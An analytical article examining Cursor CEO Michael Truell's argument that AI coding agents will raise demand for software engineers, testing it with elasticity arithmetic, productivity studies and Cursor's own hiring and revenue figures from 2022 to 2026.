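# Michael Truell on AI coding tools and the future demand for software engineers

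## Truell's 2025 argument that AI will increase demand for engineers

Michael Truell is an American programmer and the chief executive of Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes one of the most widely used AI tools for writing software. He grew up in New York City and started coding at eleven to make his own mobile games, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Michael Truell?*. In 2022 he founded the company, whose legal name is Anysphere, with three fellow students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger. Goel and Rollet (2026), in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, write that he had graduated, while Quiroz-Gutierrez says he dropped out. The founders first spent about six months on an AI assistant for mechanical engineers, though none of them worked in that field. They then switched to programming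 and launched Cursor in March 2023.

Cursor is an AI code editor, similar to a word processor but for programs. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edits as they type. It also includes a coding agent, an AI system that follows instructions in ordinary language by editing files, running commands and returning finished work. That work often arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code that the team merges once someone accepts it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion and closed the deal on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). In announcing the sale, Cursor said the main attraction was computing power to train stronger models of its own. The app has been renamed Grok Build as of 30 November 2026, according to Bonifacic's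 *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). "Cursor" here means the company and its tool, both before and after the renaming.

Since 2025, Truell has argued that tools like his will increase demand for software engineers. He has a commercial interest in that forecast because he sells to engineers, and it would be awkward to tell them that his product will put them out of work. In *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, he told Newton (2025) that Cursor mainly aims to help people who build software for a living, and that amateurs bring in little of its revenue. But the managers who sign the contracts might like to hear that they need fewer engineers. In mid-2025, Cursor also began to measure subscribers' monthly allowances by computing used instead of requests made, so its revenue can grow with the amount of AI work per engineer even if the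 number of engineers does not.

### The argument on Lenny's Podcast

Truell made his case on 1 May 2025 in *The rise of Cursor*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast published by Lenny's Newsletter. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, said that people kept predicting AI would write all the code, yet the companies building AI models had many engineering jobs open. He asked Truell whether that hiring would slow down once agents did the building. According to the programme page, Rachitsky may be an investor in the companies he discusses.

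Truell answered that he expected a "long messy middle" rather than a sudden jump to a world in which people step back and ask for finished software. Humans would stay "in the driver's seat". Even in the end state, he thought, it would still matter that people could control everything about their software, and doing so would take professionals. He also argued that programs that sound simple to an outsider take an enormous amount of labour, so a lot of software that people would like to have never gets built. If software cost less to build, he argued, people would want far more of it. He granted that this was not a new idea, and concluded that, long into the future, "there will actually be more demand for engineers".

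So he has a premise about cost and a premise about control, and they do different work in the argument.

Truell's evidence that software is expensive to make comes mostly from a job he once had at a biotechnology company. He wrote internal tools for the staff there because the products on the market fitted the company's work so badly, and his colleagues wanted far more of these tools than he had time to write. He also said that simple productivity software costs as much to make as a blockbuster film. He also told Newton that programmers at a large, established company like Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, have to fit every change into tens of millions of lines of existing code. Outsiders never see this, he said, so they underestimate how inefficient professional programming is and wonder why new versions take so long.

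The biotechnology story is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it is plausible that much useful software does not exist because nobody could afford to write it. Colleagues who ask an in-house programmer for a tool do not pay for it themselves, so a long list of requests shows only that people want more software when it costs them nothing. Jobs depend on how much more software a company would buy at, say, half the present price, which the list does not show.

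Truell's argument relies on what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can raise total use of it. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. In Truell's version, engineers' time corresponds to coal and software to steam power. Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

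In August 2025, Newton suggested to Truell that an eight-hour programming day might now be more like five or six. Truell agreed that at some companies, though not all, work that once took eight hours now takes five or six. But he did not think programmers were working shorter hours, because there is "a ton of elasticity with software". In other words, people want so much more software that programmers use the time saved to build more.

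Unchanged hours are weak evidence for this, because most programmers are paid a salary for a full week and would work it whether or not demand for software grew. When the same work takes less time, employers seldom shorten the working day. They usually hire fewer people the following year, and programmers' hours would stay the same in the meantime.

### How elastic demand would have to be

Truell gave no figure for the elasticity. A small calculation, which comes from neither him nor the sources, shows roughly how much depends on it.

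Let A be the output of one engineer compared with before, and let e be the price elasticity of demand for software. Suppose that wages stay fixed and that the price of software falls exactly in step with the labour it takes. Then the price drops to 1/A of its old level. At a constant elasticity, people respond by buying A^e times as much software. Since each engineer now produces A times as much, the number of engineers it takes to build all this changes by a factor of

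A^e / A = A^(e−1).

Going from eight hours to five gives A = 8/5 = 1.6. If the elasticity e is 1.5, employment changes by a factor of 1.6^0.5, or about 1.26, which means 26 percent more engineers. If e is 0.5, the factor is about 0.79, and employment falls by roughly a fifth. People buy more software in both cases. If e is exactly 1, the extra demand offsets the extra productivity and employment stays the same.

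| Engineers' time for the same software | A | Engineers if e = 0.5 | Engineers if e = 1 | Engineers if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours becomes six | 1.33 | × 0.87 | × 1 | × 1.15 |
| Eight hours becomes five | 1.6 | × 0.79 | × 1 | × 1.26 |
| AI does 90 percent of the work | 10 | × 0.32 | × 1 | × 3.16 |

The bottom row, where AI does 90 percent of the work, becomes more relevant as agents improve. Output must then rise tenfold just to keep headcount level. It could rise by more than that if demand is elastic, which would add jobs, but if demand is inelastic, two thirds of the jobs disappear. A single elasticity also probably would not hold over so large a fall in price. People will presumably order the programs they want most first, and after that each further price cut may bring in less new business.

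The assumption about prices favors Truell's argument. Customers who buy software also pay for sales, support, computing and now AI, and Truell told Newton that the computing each Cursor user consumes would probably go up. If engineers' time makes up only half of the price and the other costs stay the same, cutting that time from eight hours to five lowers the price by about 19 percent. With e at 1.5, people then buy about 37 percent more software, but each engineer produces 60 percent more, so the number of engineers falls by about 15 percent. Under the first assumption, the same elasticity produced a 26 percent gain. To keep the number of engineers from falling, e would have to be at least about 2.3.

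Assuming fixed wages is also a simplification. If demand for engineers surged, their pay would rise, and software prices would fall less as a result. Part of the benefit would then go to higher salaries for engineers instead of new jobs.

None of this refutes the cost premise, but it isn't enough for Truell to claim that useful software goes unbuilt. He must also claim that the amount of software people buy will grow faster than each engineer's output. Neither the biotechnology anecdote nor the unchanged working day shows whether it will.

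### Who builds the extra software

The calculation also assumes that an engineer helps make every piece of software. The main objection to Truell's argument is that demand for software can rise sharply while demand for engineers falls, because customers may get the software directly from AI. His biotechnology story supports this objection as well as it supports his own argument, since the scientists who once waited for Truell to write their tools could now ask a coding agent for them.

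Some Cursor users already work this way. In June 2026, Goel and Rollet visited a pop-up café that the company runs in San Francisco and met Aneesh Dharani, a founder with no software engineering background, who credited Cursor with getting his AI flashcards startup off the ground. Another founder, Devon Lim, had used it to replace an outsourced engineer who had stopped answering messages. These cases show that the mechanism is real, since both founders built software with Cursor instead of an engineer, but two enthusiasts at a promotional café are very weak evidence about the labour market as a whole.

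The formula can account for this with a small change. If engineers go from building all software to building only a share s of it, employment changes by a factor of s × A^(e−1). In the favourable case above, where A is 1.6 and e is 1.5, the 26 percent gain disappears once s falls to about 0.79. That would happen if customers built just over a fifth of the world's software without engineers.

Truell's reply has to rest on his premise that professionals need precise control over their software, for which he has given several reasons. On Lenny's Podcast he said that people who vibe code, meaning they build software by prompting an AI without reading or understanding the code, soon end up with something too big for them to change and full of decisions the AI made for them. He also thinks a chat box is too imprecise. Someone who types a request to change an app has little say over how the change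 comes out, whereas a professional needs to be able to point at a particular part of the program's logic or move something on the screen by a few pixels. He doubts that professionals will keep reading every line of code, but he also doubts that they can ignore it altogether. He expects programming languages to become more concise and closer to English, so that a person can still see how the software works and edit it.

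Part of Truell's argument is a preference rather than a forecast. He told Rachitsky that he and his Cursor co-founders want people to have control, both for personal reasons and because the models of the time had serious flaws. Their preference is not evidence of what customers will pay for. A hospital or a bank may well insist on having someone answerable for every decision in its software, but a small shop that wants a booking page may not care who made the decisions as long as the page works.

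Even if software development still needs a human in control, it does not follow that the human must be an engineer. If programs come to read more like English, a biologist who wants a tool will be able to inspect and correct it without help. Truell told Newton that building software will eventually become far more accessible. He said that designers were already making prototypes with AI, and that people in non-technical jobs were contributing small bug fixes to professional projects. If Cursor succeeds in making software easy to control, that would weaken the case that engineers are needed to control it.

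Truell also has an answer to this, probably his best, because it does not depend on what AI cannot do. He told Newton that most people have no interest in making their own tools. Even if anyone could build software, he thinks only about 5 percent of the world would care enough to do it, and everybody else would use what they made. Everyday life supports this idea of division of labour to some degree, since plenty of people who could cook every meal or do their own taxes pay somebody else. Yet 5 percent of the world is some 400 million people, many times the number who program for a living today, and many of them could be scientists, designers or shopkeepers who enjoy tinkering. Truell's argument makes it plausible that specialists will survive, but it does not establish whether they will be professional engineers or how many will be employed.

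In 2025 Truell also expected the change to take decades. He applied the control premise to the end state too, so fast progress in AI would not be enough to refute it. But without the cost premise, it gives little reason to expect more demand for engineers. If professionals must stay in charge but the amount of software hardly grows, fewer of them will be needed as each gets more done. If people want ten times the software but don't need professionals to direct its development, the extra demand goes to agents and the companies that run them. Truell's conclusion follows only if both premises are true and directing software keeps taking up engineers' time. If one engineer with good tools could direct what a hundred direct now, professionals would still control the world's software, but the amount of software would have to grow a hundredfold to keep them all employed.

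## How Truell's account of the engineer's job changed, 2025 to 2026

Truell expects professionals to stay in charge of software. If they do, the number of jobs depends partly on what being in charge involves, and his description of that work changed a good deal. In the spring of 2025 he advised engineers to give AI small tasks and check each one, but by mid-2026 he was looking forward to agents that work for days.

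### The logic designer

On Lenny's Podcast in May 2025, Truell said that being an engineer would come to feel like being "a logic designer". He said designers had good tools for drawing how software looks, but the best way to express its logic was still to write the code. He expected engineers to spend more time specifying what a program should do and less time working out how the computer would do it.

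Truell thought taste would become more valuable, though he admitted that "taste" might be the wrong word. He meant having the right idea of what to build, not an eye for colours and animations. He thought carefulness would become less valuable, but not soon. People who trusted AI too much were making apps with glaring faults, and he said engineers were still very far from being able to relax.

Engineers are not the only people who have taste in this sense. Product managers, for example, already have the job of deciding what to build. Engineers have a stronger claim to logic design. Someone has to decide what happens when two people edit the same record at once, or when a customer's payment goes through twice, and most customers never think of such cases. But thinking of them is a kind of carefulness, so logic design may be harder to separate from carefulness than Truell suggested.

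His practical advice at the time was cautious. He said the customers who did best with AI relied on autocomplete and gave agents only small, well-defined tasks. They specified a little, reviewed the result, then specified a little more. This took about as long as writing one long instruction, an approach he thought would probably end in disaster. He said junior engineers tended to lean on AI for everything, while senior engineers on average underrated it and kept to their old habits. He suggested that developers find the models' limits by attempting far too much on a side project, where failure would not matter.

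Rachitsky worried that engineers would all become managers of many not very bright subordinates, constantly checking poor work. Truell answered that the best users avoided this by splitting the work up. He also wanted people to be able to make changes quickly, rather than wait weeks while a slow system did everything in the background.

### From small steps to software factories

In December 2025, Truell told a Fortune conference that programmers could increasingly step back and ask AI to do whole tasks, but he warned them not to step back too far (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds 'shaky foundations'*). He compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards or how the wiring runs. He said this may work for a quick mock-up of a game or website, but if the builder keeps adding floors, "things start to kind of crumble".

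The warning serves the interests of a company that sells a tool for looking at code, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. Later code depends on earlier decisions, so a bad decision takes more work to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

Truell's February 2026 post, *The third era of AI software development*, described three periods. In the first, programmers mainly used autocomplete, and in the second, they went back and forth with an agent one request at a time. In the third, which he said was just beginning, engineers break problems down, give larger tasks to many cloud agents working at once on their own remote computers, and review the results. Truell was now describing engineering as the manager's job that Rachitsky had dreaded. According to the post, Cursor had about two and a half Tab users for every agent user in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by February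 2026.

Two Cursor engineers showed how this works in the Latent Space podcast episode *Cursor's Third Era*. One of them, Jonas Nelle, had asked an agent to improve the error message that appears when a user tries to save a password or key that is too long. Without being told how to test the change, the agent opened the browser's developer tools, generated 5,000 letters, pasted them into the form and checked which message appeared. Earlier cloud agents could read code but usually could not run it, and Nelle said that Cursor's staff used them for small wording changes. The staff now use cloud agents to build new features.

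As agents write more code, people have more to review, which Nelle called a new bottleneck. Cursor's agents therefore return a video of the program running. He said the video is an easier place to start than a giant list of changes but does not replace reading the code. For some hard-to-reproduce bugs, though, he said an engineer who has seen videos from before and after the fix will merge it in about 90 seconds.

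Approving code from a ninety-second video is hard to reconcile with Truell's comparison to a house. A video can show that a feature works, but not the code behind it, which is the wiring in his comparison. Ninety seconds may be enough for a small fix that the company could reverse the next morning. But if engineers start approving whole features this way, they are still vibe coding, even though their tests are better.

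Truell went further in an undated interview from around the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*. He said that some customers no longer start every task by hand. Their agents fix reported bugs, update the outside code that a program relies on, and patch security holes as they turn up. Although he had wanted humans in control a year earlier, he was now excited about agents that run productively for hours or days, and about "software factories" that keep improving a company's programs automatically.

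He also said that people with no engineering background can now build their own internal tools, conceding part of the objection that customers will get software without engineers. In August 2025 he had told Newton that letting anyone build professional-grade software was still some way off, but an internal tool doesn't have to be professional-grade.

The software engineer Addy Osmani responded to Truell's ideas in February with *The Factory Model* (2026), which argued that coding has changed dramatically but the core of software engineering has not. Programmers have been moving to higher levels of abstraction since the field began, and on this view directing agents is one more step. NTT Research's *Upgrade 2026* (2026), which summarises a talk by a Cursor employee, lends this some support. It describes the bottlenecks moving from writing code to planning, design and review, all of which were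 already part of the job. But these tasks may not occupy as many people as before, especially if agents learn to do them too.

### His forecasts and what happened

In mid-2025 Truell told Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery that within six to twelve months engineers might hand 20 or 25 percent of their job to AI from start to finish. When Newton asked him for an update in August, he said these things were hard to predict, but he thought that in the "bull case" AI could, in a year or so, do over half of programming as it then existed. In the February 2026 post, he wrote that 35 percent of Cursor's merged pull requests came from cloud agents and predicted that such agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year.

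Put side by side, these percentages look like points on one rising curve, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 percent | Forecast for the first half of 2026 | Share of an engineer's whole job handed to AI |
| Over half | "Bull case" for about August 2026 | Share of 2025-style programming that AI could do from a written instruction |
| 35 percent | February 2026 | Share of Cursor's merged pull requests made by cloud agents |
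| Over 60 percent | 2026 | Share of code originating with AI at average large companies, according to NTT Research |
| Up to 97.3 percent | 2026 | The same share at Cursor, according to NTT Research |

An engineer's job includes meetings, planning and review, so AI could do half the programming and still do much less than half the job. Pull requests also vary widely in size. Suppose a team merges 100 of them, of which cloud agents made 35 and people made the other 65 in four hours each. If each of the agents' 35 would have taken a person half an hour, the agents did about 6 percent of the work. If each would have taken eight hours, they did about 52 percent. The pull request count also leaves out agents that work in the editor on a programmer's own machine, so AI's total share at Cursor was presumably higher than the cloud agents' share.

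The share of code written by AI, by contrast, can overstate how much of the job engineers have handed off. Even when a model writes 97 percent of the code, an engineer may still make every decision and check every line.

There is little sign that the pull request figure climbed rapidly after February. The programme for a May 2026 conference session, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), attributed "30%+" of Cursor's internal merged pull requests to cloud agents. That might be an older number or a cautious rounding, so it doesn't show a decline. Even if the share stayed flat, the amount of work done could have grown, because pull requests are getting bigger. In Cursor's published usage data, the median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, while AI edits per developer nearly tripled.

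The same data show how much steering cloud agents still needed in June 2026. About a third of conversations with a single instruction led to a pull request, and the team merged 67 percent of those. Over four fifths of conversations with twelve or more turns led to a pull request, and the team merged 59 percent of those. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22 percent of the one-instruction conversations ending in merged code, against at least 47 percent of the long ones. Some of the gap must come from people giving up early on hopeless tasks, and in some short conversations people may never have wanted a pull request. Still, the pattern is closer to the way of working Truell advised in 2025, specifying a little and reviewing a little, than to a factory that runs itself.

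The typical customer also does not work the way Truell describes in his account of the third era. In one four-week period, 86.6 percent of Cursor's most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of users between the median and the top tenth.

Truell's forecast of 20 to 25 percent has probably come true at Cursor and for its keenest customers, but nobody has measured it for engineers in general. The "bull case" was about what AI could do, and it looks reasonable for well-specified programming tasks, given how far agents have come. His forecast about the vast majority of development work runs until February 2027. The spring figures would have to rise steeply for it to come true even at Cursor, let alone across the industry.

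### The obstacles he named

Truell told Newton in August 2025 that several technical problems kept AI from doing 100 percent of programming. Models could not learn on the job as a new employee does. They were poor at using graphical software, a skill they would need to click through the programs they had made. They could stay coherent for minutes or sometimes hours, but not for a task that would take a person weeks.

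The problem with graphical software has largely gone, because agents can now see and use what they build. In one demonstration on Latent Space, an agent investigated a complaint that images a user had removed from a message were still being sent. It attached several images through the ordinary file window, removed some, pressed send and saw the bug. It then fixed the code and repeated the steps to check that the fix worked. Nelle said that a first attempt at a task often needs two or three follow-ups.

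Agents have also become much better at staying coherent over weeks of work. Early in 2026 Cursor had a group of agents work for close to a week on a web browser, and they produced over a million lines of code. Outsiders at first had trouble building it from the code. Once the project included instructions, the programmer Simon Willison got it to run and found that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. In November 2026 Anthropic described a much stronger result in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Dozens of agents under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

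The Fermat project meets Truell's test of work worth weeks of human time. It is also an unusually favourable case for agents, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step and the goal never changes. A booking system has no such checker, and its owner may change the requirements halfway through. The project removes most of the doubt about whether teams of agents can sustain long work, but it doesn't show how well they do it when nobody can say exactly what counts as correct.

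AI's ability to learn on the job seems to have changed least. Truell saw two possible solutions, both with big flaws. Developers could enlarge the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take in at once, or they could collect new training data every time they wanted a model to learn something. Cursor's cloud agents mostly rely on the first approach. Users write standing instructions in a file for the agent to read, and Cursor's staff sometimes give one agent the transcript of another's work so that it can continue the work or find the mistake. Good notes can help an agent a lot, but an agent that has to reread them every time it starts work has not learned the job.

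These obstacles were among Truell's reasons for saying that the whole change would take decades. He thought that consequential ideas in machine learning arrive about once every three years, and he recalled that in 2017 people expected self-driving cars within a year. Six months after that interview, he expected agents to be doing most development work within twelve months. Both forecasts could be right, since the last few percent of a job can take far longer than the first 90 percent. But an engineer choosing a career would plan very differently depending on which forecast they used.

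### What studies of Cursor users found

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to use the tool. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025) compared companies that were already using Cursor with companies that did not use it during the period. Merged pull requests at the companies using Cursor rose 39 percent relative to the others, and the share of changes they later reversed did not rise significantly. If every pull request represented the same amount of work, an eight-hour task would take about five hours and 45 minutes, close to the five or six hours Truell accepted in 2025.

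But the companies chose whether to use Cursor, so those that did may have been speeding up for other reasons. The data also came from Cursor.

Sarkar's result on experience does not fit well with Truell's remark that senior engineers underrate AI. Workers accepted the agent's code about 6 percent more often for each standard deviation of experience, while juniors were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. Perhaps seniors give clearer instructions, or can tell sooner whether the result is good. Either explanation would mean that skills people built up before agents existed help them direct agents.

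A randomised trial from early 2025 had a very different result. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they used AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude models of the time. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement is a good reason to distrust any productivity figure based on engineers' own impressions.

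METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, and the range again included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were the tasks where it helped most. It therefore decided to redesign the experiment. The results suggest that the slowdown had gone by late 2025, but they provide little evidence about the cloud agents of late 2026.

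### Where juniors would learn judgement

Truell's account does not explain how people would become good at the job. Engineers have usually acquired judgement by writing code, breaking things and finding out why. Beginners often start with small bug fixes, which teach them how a large program fits together. In May 2025 Truell described bug fixes as an ideal task for an agent, because a few words are enough to specify the task and the correct result. If agents take that work, junior engineers may lose the practice that would have taught them to supervise agents.

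Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, discussed the future of the profession with experienced engineers at a retreat in February 2026. Its report argued that companies still need juniors, because AI gets new hires past the early months in which they cost more than they contribute, and because they have fewer old habits to unlearn. The report expressed more concern about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. The engineers at the retreat considered apprenticeships and job rotation as remedies, but knew of no organisation that had solved the problem.

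A junior who becomes productive sooner has not necessarily learned more. With an agent's help, a junior can deliver a working fix in the first week without understanding the bug, and the employer won't notice the gap for a while. Asking juniors to diagnose some bugs themselves before using an agent would probably help, but it takes time the company could save, and the engineers it trains may then leave for a competitor that spent nothing on their training.

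## How Cursor has hired, 2022 to 2026

Like other employers, Cursor has to choose between training engineers and finding people who already have judgement. Under Truell, it has put enormous effort into finding such people. He told Newton in August 2025 that he spent much of his time on hiring, because even very good managers can do only so much if the people doing the work aren't excellent.

### The first hires

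The four founders hired roughly the first 75 employees themselves, without recruiters. Truell said on Lenny's Podcast that they had been so patient that "we actually hired too slow to begin with". They had also spent a lot of time on the wrong candidates, looking for very young people from well-known universities who had collected the usual honours there, a profile close to the founders' own. Some of their best early recruits were much further into their careers. Cursor still hired some very young people, but they often looked less like the standard prodigy.

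Truell said the founders also had to learn how to interest people who were not looking for a job, and that they sometimes spent years recruiting one candidate. They wanted curious, blunt people who were hard to excite, because the AI industry produces so much noise. He thought hiring such people had let Cursor manage with very little formal process.

It is hard to say how much the slow start in hiring held the company back. Cursor's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, reached $100 million in January 2025, when the company had fewer than 60 people. With more staff, it might have built a better product sooner, or the founders might have made more of the hiring mistakes Truell described.

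### The two-day project

Cursor's best-known hiring method is a work trial. Truell told Rachitsky that candidates spent two days at the office, where they built a project from a fixed list, largely on their own, and ate several meals with the team. Cursor did not use the code they wrote. Truell had expected to drop the trial after the first few hires, but the company was still using it with almost 60 staff.

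Cursor was still using the trial in November 2025, when Truell spoke to Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a summary of the interview, Founderboat's *Cursor CEO on Scaling Through 'Mayhem' and the Coming 'iPhone Moment'*, all engineering and design candidates did the trial, working on a frozen copy of Cursor's code. Truell said it tested qualities that ordinary coding interviews miss, such as product sense, initiative, and the ability to find one's way through a large program. Product sense is close to what he calls taste, so the trial suits his idea of the engineer's future job better than a timed puzzle would.

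He did not tell Rachitsky whether candidates could use AI during the two days, so it is unclear whether the project tested how well they could direct and check a coding agent or whether they could do the work themselves.

Truell argued that the trial takes little of his staff's time, since they spread the hours of a normal one-day interview over two days. The candidate, however, gives up two full days without pay. Goel and Rollet report in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* that some trials lasted weeks. One former employee told them about a candidate for a management job who spent a month at Cursor and met almost everyone before the company decided it could probably find someone better. The former employee also remembered a late-night email asking them to come in at nine the next morning for a series of coding projects. On Reddit, someone who claimed to have interviewed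 at Cursor called the unpaid trials exploitative and unethical.

These accounts are anonymous, and Cursor declined to comment on the article. But even the official two days are easier for a student to spare than for a parent with a full-time job. This is an odd way to screen applicants, because Cursor had decided it was too focused on the very young.

### Users, start-ups and rivals

Many early recruits were already using the product. Cursor opened a server on Discord, a group chat service, in February 2023, and it now has more than 37,000 members, according to eFinancialCareers. Truell said in a June 2026 speech that Cursor had hired many people from the server (Lake, 2026, *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*). Members discussed the tool and reported its faults, so the founders could see how they thought about the product before interviewing them. Truell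 also regularly searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and the social network X for strong engineers.

The writer Brie Wolfson spent 60 days inside Cursor in 2025. BusinessDay, summarising her account, says the company scouts for talent rather than filling set vacancies. Truell had similarly encouraged Rachitsky's listeners to get in touch even if Cursor had no suitable role for them.

Truell sometimes hired people by buying their companies. In November 2024 Cursor acquired Supermaven, whose founder, Jacob Jackson, had earlier built one of the first AI autocomplete tools for programmers. The two teams were working on similar models, and Jackson later helped build the models behind Tab. In July 2025 Cursor bought Koala, which made software for sales teams, and took on several of its engineers but not the product. Truell told Casado that Cursor's purchases up to then were part of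 doing "anything possible to get the most talented people". According to Founderboat, Cursor's recruiting efforts also included flying across the world to see a candidate who had already said no.

In mid-2025 Cursor recruited Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who had led work on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but they returned to Anthropic within a couple of weeks. Truell told Newton that Claude Code was their creation and that they still had a lot to do on it. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's.

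These hires are weak evidence about total demand for engineers. Jackson, the Koala engineers, Cherny and Wu all already had jobs. Hiring such people raises Cursor's headcount, but the number of working engineers rises only if their old employers replace them and the chain of hires eventually reaches somebody who had no job. Employers can compete fiercely for a few hundred exceptional people even when ordinary programmers are struggling to find work.

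### Headcount and revenue

Cursor is one company that uses AI very heavily and has not stopped needing more people. Truell told Anthropic that it had grown from 15 people to 700 in two years.

Most of that growth came after spring 2025, when he told Rachitsky that the company was "going on 60". In August he told Newton it had about 150 employees, and *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* (Au Yeung, 2025) put the number at 250 later in the year. Revenue grew at a similar pace. It was $300 million a year in spring 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter, and Silicon Canals reports $500 million for that June and over $1 billion for November. It was about $3 billion in May 2026 and $4 billion in June, according to Silicon Canals for the June figure.

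| Period | Staff | Annualised revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 60 | $300 million | $5.0 million |
| Summer 2025 | 150 | $500 million | $3.3 million |
| Late 2025 | 250 | $1 billion | $4.0 million |
| May to June 2026 | 700 | $3 billion to $4 billion | $4.3 million to $5.7 million |

From the first row to the last, Cursor's staff grew almost twelvefold and its revenue grew ten- to thirteenfold. Over the same period, its engineers went from mostly using autocomplete to having agents build whole features. Revenue per employee ended close to where it began, though it would probably have risen sharply if agents had been replacing staff on a large scale.

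The staff and revenue figures in the table match less closely than they appear to, because they don't come from exactly the same dates. Sources also disagree about the last headcount. Lake said Cursor had "300-plus employees" in June 2026, which would mean at least $10 million of revenue per employee and would suggest that Cursor had become much less dependent on extra staff. Truell's figure of 700 is more likely to be right, since he runs the company and 300 fits its size around the end of 2025.

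Revenue is also a poor measure of what Cursor's own people produce, because customers pay Cursor partly for models that other companies built and run. One employee told Goel and Rollet that Cursor had at one point accounted for roughly 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Much of the money Cursor collected therefore went to another company's staff and computers. If Cursor moved customers to its own models, it could keep more of each dollar and need more researchers without any change in revenue per employee.

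Cursor is also an unusual employer. It sells tools that other companies are rushing to buy, so it would be growing quickly even if those tools were reducing the number of engineers everywhere else. Some of its growth also came from taking customers from rivals. Truell told Rachitsky that Cursor was in "land grab mode", because most potential customers used either no such tool or one that was improving more slowly. He also said that any lead in this market could vanish, and that extra research would keep yielding benefits for years. These would be good reasons for Cursor to hire engineers even if total demand for them were falling.

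### How many of them are engineers

The 700 includes salespeople, lawyers and all other staff, so it does not show how many engineers Cursor employs. The best clue to engineers' early share of the staff is a remark Truell made to Rachitsky when the company had almost 60 people. He said that many software companies with about 40 engineers would have more than 100 staff in total, which implies that Cursor had about 40 engineers, or two thirds of its staff.

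The engineering share has probably fallen since then. Truell said in 2025 that Cursor had kept sales and operations unusually small and needed to build them up. Jobmeerkat's *Cursor*, a job board page from November 2026, listed 79 openings at the company. At least 19 were in customer success, marketing, sales or business development, including posts in Japan, Singapore and Australia. This looks much more like a normal company filling vacancies than the talent scouting of 2025. The other 60 could include many engineering jobs, so the page does not give a reliable engineering share.

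Some of the 19 are hard to classify. Nine were in customer success, but most of those had titles such as solutions architect or field engineer. People in these jobs typically help customers set up a product to work with their own systems, and they usually need to understand code. If this work grows while companies need fewer people to write software, a count of job titles could show rising demand for engineers even though what engineers do had changed a great deal.

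Cursor would have many more engineers than before even if engineers became a much smaller share of its staff. The figures below are illustrative and start from 40 engineers in spring 2025.

| Engineers' share of 700 staff | Engineers | Growth since spring 2025 | Revenue per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 467 | 11.7 times | $6.4 million to $8.6 million |
| Half | 350 | 8.8 times | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |
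| One fifth | 140 | 3.5 times | $21 million to $29 million |

In spring 2025 revenue per engineer was about $7.5 million. If Cursor still had only 40 engineers, they would now make up less than 6 percent of its staff, which is not believable for a company that builds its own models. So Cursor has almost certainly hired many more engineers while handing most of its coding to AI. But if engineers' share of staff is now closer to a fifth than to two thirds, each one supports about three times as much revenue as before. That would be a large saving in engineering labour, even though revenue per employee has held steady.

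AI has also replaced some of other staff's work. Truell told a Fortune conference in December 2025 that AI had automated about 80 percent of employees' internal support tickets (Nolan, 2025). A help desk for a few hundred people is small, so this can have saved only a few jobs.

All the headcounts are from before SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026, and the effect on staffing is still unclear. Wayt, Bratton and Woo reported in *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount* that Cursor employees were visiting the offices of SpaceX's AI unit within weeks of the April deal. On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that the unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. That gives him a reason to keep good model researchers, but not necessarily two sales teams. Cursor was still recruiting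 in the autumn, since 58 of the 79 openings on Jobmeerkat were less than a month old.

### The 2,000-person company

When Newton asked how big he wanted Cursor to be, Truell said he liked a nimble team but would have to hire a lot more people over the next couple of years. He wondered whether a thriving technology company could do really important work with at most about 2,000 people, and said he was excited to find out.

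If revenue per employee stayed at its mid-2026 level, Cursor would have 2,000 employees when its annual revenue reached about $9 billion to $11 billion, around three times its mid-2026 revenue. To grow further without hiring, it would have to increase revenue per employee, which it had not managed to do in the previous year. Because SpaceX now owns Cursor, nobody may ever find out whether it could have stayed that small on its own.

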